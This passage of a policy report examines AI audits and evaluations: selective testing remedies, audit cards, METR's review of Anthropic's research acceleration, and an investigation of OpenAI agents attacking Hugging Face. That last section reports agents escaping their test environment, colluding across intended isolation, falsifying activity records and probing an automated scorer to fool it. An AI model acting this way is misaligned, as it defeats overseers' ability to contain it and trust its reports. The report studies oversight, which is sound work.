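The city is also considering a separate office for AI complaints. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect city employees, but doesn't change the audits. None of these measures sets a pass mark or stops employers from choosing their auditors. Better enforcement should expose missing and defective audits, but an employer could still fully comply with an audit that reveals little about how its software treats people.

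The Center for Democracy and Technology cites this law in its warning about badly designed assessment, because the law's scope appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed employers' behavior. A narrow audit can also do harm. An employer with a good published ratio can show it to critics, while a candidate whom the software rejected because of age or disability learns nothing from it and may find it harder to be believed.

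### Remedies and what each one stops

Several remedies would limit a client's ability to choose a flattering test. Each stops a different kind of abuse, so a client that accepts only one can usually still get the result it wants.

| Remedy | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Registering the test plan in advance | Changing the pass mark or dropping a topic after seeing the results | A weak plan, or secret trial runs before registration |
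| A required common core | Leaving out well-known risks or setting a very low mark for them | Faults specific to one client's product |
| Hidden cases held by the tester | Adjusting the product to known questions | A narrow choice of topics |
| Publication of every run | Reporting only a lucky pass | Runs that nobody outside the client knows about |
| A statement of scope beside any certificate | Readers assuming that a pass covers more than it does | A poor test, accurately described |

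Registration works much as it does for clinical trials. Before the first run, the tester files the plan with a body that the client doesn't control. For a bank's chatbot, the plan would list the version under test, the topics, the number of questions, the grading rules, the pass mark and the number of runs. The bank could still change the plan for a good reason, such as an error in the answer key, but readers would see when it changed and why.

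A bank could get around registration by testing privately until it found a plan that its chatbot passed, and then registering that plan. Hidden cases make this much harder, because a chatbot that passes the bank's own questions may still fail the tester's. The tester should also ask the bank for a signed list of earlier tests. A dishonest bank could leave some out, but signing a false list is riskier than staying silent.

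The best protection against a narrow scope is a common core, which a shared standard could provide along with modules. In New York, a core could require separate results for each type of job, a count of candidates with missing data, and impact ratios at the cutoff the employer actually uses. Randomly assigning testers would help less, because even a strict auditor can only answer the questions in the brief.

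Publishing every test run would do the most to stop selective reporting, but clients will resist it more than any other remedy. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public repository for audits. If auditors had to file every audit there themselves, a client could no longer hide a bad one or overwrite it a year later.

However, a client that expects a bad result to end up in court may avoid testing, or decide that the law doesn't cover its software. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body had offered employers protection for publishing the audits the city required. Lawmakers could give employers a short period to fix a problem before the regulator imposes a fine. But they shouldn't stop rejected candidates from suing, since that would protect employers at the expense of the people the audits are for.

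The simplest remedy is a statement of what the test covered. It might read: "This system was tested in November 2026 on 400 English questions about fees and lost cards. It was not tested on fraud attempts, complaints or other languages." The statement should appear next to the certificate in type of the same size, not in an appendix. It wouldn't improve a bad test, but Spanish-speaking customers would at least know that the system hadn't been tested in their language.

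### Audit cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for the context readers need to interpret an evaluation. The evaluator fills in six kinds of information and, throughout the card, should justify their choices, state the assumptions behind them and admit the limitations.

To see how much of this evaluators already disclosed, the researchers read 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers. They gave each report 0 for leaving an item out, 1 for covering it minimally and 2 for covering it thoroughly.

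| Part of the card | What the reader should learn | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The scope and purpose of the test, and when its results expire | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access | What the evaluators could see, and their time, computing power and funding | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who chose and paid the evaluators, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
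| Review | Who checked the work, and how readers can report errors | 1.10 |

The reports were weakest on the items that would reveal a client's influence. Only three of the 20 gave any information about how the company selected people, what it paid them or what conflicts of interest they had, and those three mostly described the people hired to provide human scores for comparison, not the evaluators. Seven reports described the evaluators' access and resources. None stated what would make its results out of date.

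These scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a careful evaluation with a brief report would score badly. The reports are also fairly old, and some newer arrangements, such as the published terms of Transluce's pilot with OpenAI, disclose far more. But rules have been slow to require such disclosure. Staufer and colleagues checked 21 laws, standards and company policies, and found that eight called for disclosure about the integrity of the process and only two called for disclosure about access.

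Audit cards would also suit application tests. A bank's card could state that the results expire when the bank changes the model, the instructions or the fee table. It should also list when the bank set the pass mark and every earlier run, because a reader can't otherwise tell a first attempt from a fifth. A dishonest client could still falsify the card, so for important decisions somebody needs the power to check it.

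### Private tests and public claims

When a bank tests its chatbot only to decide whether to launch it, there is no outside reader to mislead. The bank can reasonably choose a narrow test if the chatbot has a narrow job. The main danger is that the project team will persuade itself that the chatbot passed. To prevent this, the bank should set the plan and pass mark in advance, as the insurer would for its claims assistant, and count every run, but it doesn't need to publish anything.

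Secrecy can make a private test more honest, because people look harder for faults when their findings won't be used against them. DLA Piper suggests that New York employers consider having outside lawyers review their bias audits under legal privilege, which generally prevents an opponent in court from obtaining the review. This is a good way to find and fix problems, but it also lets an employer learn privately that its software is biased while showing the public a more flattering audit.

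A test that others will rely on needs stricter rules. Customers need a short statement of its scope. A regulator needs the registered plan and every run, including the failures. A court usually has to decide what happened to particular people, so passing on average may not help the defendant much. Bana told Dunham that for hiring software, the legal exposure "sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor". Vendors may be exposed too, since the judge in a lawsuit against the software company Workday has ruled that it can count as an employer under federal discrimination law.

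The bank should therefore decide before a test whether it will ever show the result to outsiders. If a private test goes well and the bank then wants to advertise the result, it should commission a new test under the stricter rules, because it would not have advertised a failure.

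## Do outside findings change what developers do?

Even a strict, well-chosen test protects people only if somebody acts on the result. A bank that reads a bad report on a model can choose another supplier or add safeguards, so it benefits even if the developer ignores the finding. The public may not benefit in that case. For example, a company that isn't a customer can't switch suppliers to keep the model from attacking its computers, so it is safer only if the developer changes something, by choice or because somebody forces it to. Most of the evidence on whether developers make changes in response to outside findings concerns frontier models.

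### How companies responded to 179 serious findings

The broadest evidence comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center. It covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. They then looked at how companies responded to 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk.

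A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The mitigation also had to be proportionate to the risk, and the company had to credit the finding explicitly. By this standard, 154 of the 179 findings (86%) got no response. The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

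These rules make the result easy to misread. Suppose an outside team shows that a jailbreak gets weapons advice out of a model, and the developer adds a filter to block it. The study counts this as a response only if the developer credits the team. Companies can have good reasons to stay silent, since describing a fix may help attackers. For developers to have responded to most of the 179 findings, they would need to have fixed at least 65 of the 154 with no counted response, or about 42%, without saying so. Public evidence can't rule that out.

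Public evidence can also make developers look better than they are. A company may credit an outsider for a change it had already planned, or announce a fix that doesn't work. The 86% is therefore a good measure of how rarely companies publicly explain their response, but not of how often they ignore a problem. A bank that reads about a flaw in its supplier's model should ask the supplier in writing whether it has fixed the flaw, and repeat the test if it can.

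Some findings may arrive too late to act on. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, which leaves the developer little time to fix anything.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's claims about automated AI research several times in 2026, so this case shows a developer's response in more detail than a count can. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It found that Anthropic's survey of how staff used the model was too small and poorly framed to show much, and that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before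 fully automating it.

In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic did estimate this speed-up, possibly in response to METR, though it could have planned to do so anyway. The public version put it at less than a factor of two. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two, which applies if the company observes or expects AI to help it make two years' normal progress in one.

METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the private version's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than two" was accurate for that indicator, but few readers would have guessed how close to two it was.

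In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then. Chan and Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration overall. The disagreement was as much about emphasis as fact, because most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

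METR published a second report the same day, based on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation for the speedup and thought the main cause was probably help from AI itself. It saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

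METR also explained how it could be wrong. The faster progress might be limited to tasks a computer can grade, or Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, making the recent pace look faster. Readers can't judge these possibilities well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra, who had no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redactions cover METR's reasons for thinking AI is sustaining the faster pace. The public therefore got some evidence that progress had doubled but much less on why, which matters more for safety.

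### What Anthropic did afterward

Anthropic's public statements changed quickly around the time of METR's reports. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the company's share prospectus, which account for three of the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 26 | Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward |
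| November 2 | It added that this had already happened once, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| November 5 | METR published its two reports |
| November 10 | Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |
| November 30 | Its chief executive announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the next model |
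| December 4 | It published its pretraining loss curve, a record of how well successive models predict text |

The evidence that METR was responsible for everything after November 5 is weak. Three days before METR published, Anthropic had already warned that it might soon meet the threshold. METR may have influenced that warning, since it had been studying the company's data since August. Anthropic's November 10 determination could also have been partly a response to METR, but Anthropic based it on forecasts that the public can't see. The company had redacted material from METR's report, including forecasts for future models.

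The law on selling shares may have mattered as much as METR did. A company can be sued if its prospectus misleads investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

The later steps have even less connection to METR. Anthropic's chief executive said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. The company's chief science officer presented the loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) as a reply to OpenAI, which had published its own in November.

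Accepting that it had met the threshold also committed Anthropic to only limited measures. Under its safety policy, the company plans to record critical development work, watch for dangerous behavior by staff and AI systems, and test its models' alignment more systematically. Stricter measures are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. The training delay probably changed little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but not far enough. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

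### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at the company.

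About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the activity records that the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. This matters for any company that relies on such records to find out what its agents did.

The investigation also corrected a common account of why the models attacked Hugging Face. Weeks earlier, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) had written in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the models were trying to get the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. A developer that believed the first account might have concentrated on hiding the answers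 better, which would not have removed the reason for the attack.

The investigators' objections also led OpenAI to give them more evidence, though not to change its safeguards. The company had planned a two-day visit. After the investigators questioned how it had put the data together and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a fuller set of records.

OpenAI published its own account on the same day. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the company took about a week to discover that its agents were responsible, and admitted that earlier signals could have triggered a faster response. OpenAI said it had since started monitoring its agents' reasoning and actions more closely and was improving their isolation from the internet. It did not publish its instructions to the agents, which would help outsiders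 judge how much those instructions contributed to the attack.

Nobody can tell how many of these changes came from the outside investigation. OpenAI's report drew partly on the investigators' work, but their remit excluded OpenAI's planned fixes, its handling of the incident, and earlier incidents during training. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation would require running all the models involved and searching the training data for signs of similar behavior.

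In October, METR reported vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring. These suggest that OpenAI's improvements had not closed every gap, though some of the improvements may have come after the test. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) also reports that researchers doubted stronger controls alone would prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Wijk and colleagues are unusually frank that they worried a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this affected their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. OpenAI did not pay them, but it provided about $400,000 in computing credits.

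### Publication

Publication can change what companies do even when they have no duty to act. Freedman and Hadfield recount that after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Anthropic might never have looked if OpenAI had not disclosed the attack.

Freedman and Hadfield draw a less comforting conclusion, because both companies chose to disclose what they knew. Freedman runs Fathom, and both authors support the FRONTIER Act, so they were arguing for their own policy. They are right that no independent institution could have required the disclosures, but they overstate their case when they write that none would have discovered the incidents. Hugging Face had detected and announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

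Publishing outside findings puts the least pressure on developers when only the developer can explain the evidence or check the fix. In those cases, a contract, an insurance policy or a government order could put more pressure on them.

| Lever | Who can use it | What it can do | Does it reach models used only inside the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The tester, within its agreement | Warn buyers and embarrass the developer | Only if the developer lets testers in and lets them publish |
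| Contract clause | A deployer with enough bargaining power | Suspend the product, stop payment or end the contract | Rarely |
| Insurer's terms | A company that insures the developer or deployer | Raise the price, or refuse cover until somebody fixes the fault | Only if it insures the developer |
| Regulator's order | A government with the necessary legal power | Demand evidence, require a fix or stop the product | Yes, if the law covers internal use |

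### Contracts that let a deployer suspend or leave

A deployer can influence an application's supplier most directly through their contract. For example, a bank could require its chatbot supplier to accept tests by an independent firm. If the chatbot failed, the bank could suspend it and stop paying. The supplier would have 30 days to fix the fault, and if the chatbot failed a retest, the bank could leave without a penalty. The contract should specify how the parties choose the tester and what counts as a failure, because otherwise the supplier may dispute the test instead of fixing the chatbot.

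The contract should also say how to deal with chance. Suppose it allows a failure rate of 2%, and the tester finds 11 failures in 400 questions, or 2.75%. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 1.5% to 4.9%, so the supplier could fairly argue that the true rate is within the limit. With 16 failures, the interval runs from about 2.5% to 6.4%, which makes that argument much harder. The bank could reasonably suspend the chatbot after either result, since a suspension is easy to reverse, but it might agree to end the contract only after a result like the second.

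A contract clause works only if losing the customer would cost the supplier more than the fix. Suppose a fix costs $300,000 and one bank's contract earns the supplier $100,000 a year. If the contract had two years left, the supplier would save money by letting the bank go. If ten such banks had the same clause and accepted the same test, the supplier could lose $2 million over those two years and would almost certainly pay for the fix. This is another reason for small deployers to share a core test. Each would also need a backup supplier, because its current supplier won't take the threat to leave seriously if it has no alternative.

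Many deployers don't buy directly from the model's developer. If a software company licenses a model and builds the bank's chatbot around it, the bank's contract binds only the software company. That company needs a similar clause in its own contract with the developer, or it could owe the bank a fix that only the developer can make.

A contract can also protect the buyer but no one else. If the bank must keep the test confidential, the supplier could fix the fault for that bank and still sell the faulty version to others. The contract should therefore let the bank report serious faults to its regulator and require the supplier to warn its other customers.

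The Singapore pilot's results stayed private, so the pilot can't show how many vendors fixed a fault or lost a sale after a test.

### Insurers and regulators

An insurer can help when a deployer doesn't want to use its contract. A bank may hesitate to suspend a popular chatbot just before a busy season, but its insurer doesn't have to meet the bank's sales targets and could make cover conditional on fixing the fault and passing a retest. For catastrophic risks, however, Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers still lack a trusted outside assessment to base their terms on.

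Neither a bank nor its insurer has much power over what a developer does with an unreleased model. A regulator could have that power, for example through the emergency orders the FRONTIER Act would authorize. Government can also demand evidence that a developer has withheld from the public. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which could give lawmakers the parts of METR's report that the company redacted. Lawmakers could examine those parts without giving them to Anthropic's competitors.

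In Gujarat, more honest audits reduced pollution mainly at plants dirty enough to risk closure, which suggests that the threat of a penalty matters. Governments could still start with a milder rule than an order to fix or withdraw a model, such as giving developers 60 days to answer each serious published finding. The developer would have to state whether it had fixed the problem and who had checked the fix, or explain why it disagreed. This would fit the Belfer Center's recommendation of formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up, like those for food, drugs and finance. It would also reveal many of the silent fixes that the study could not count. If describing a fix would help attackers, the developer could give the details to the regulator and publish only the date and who checked it.
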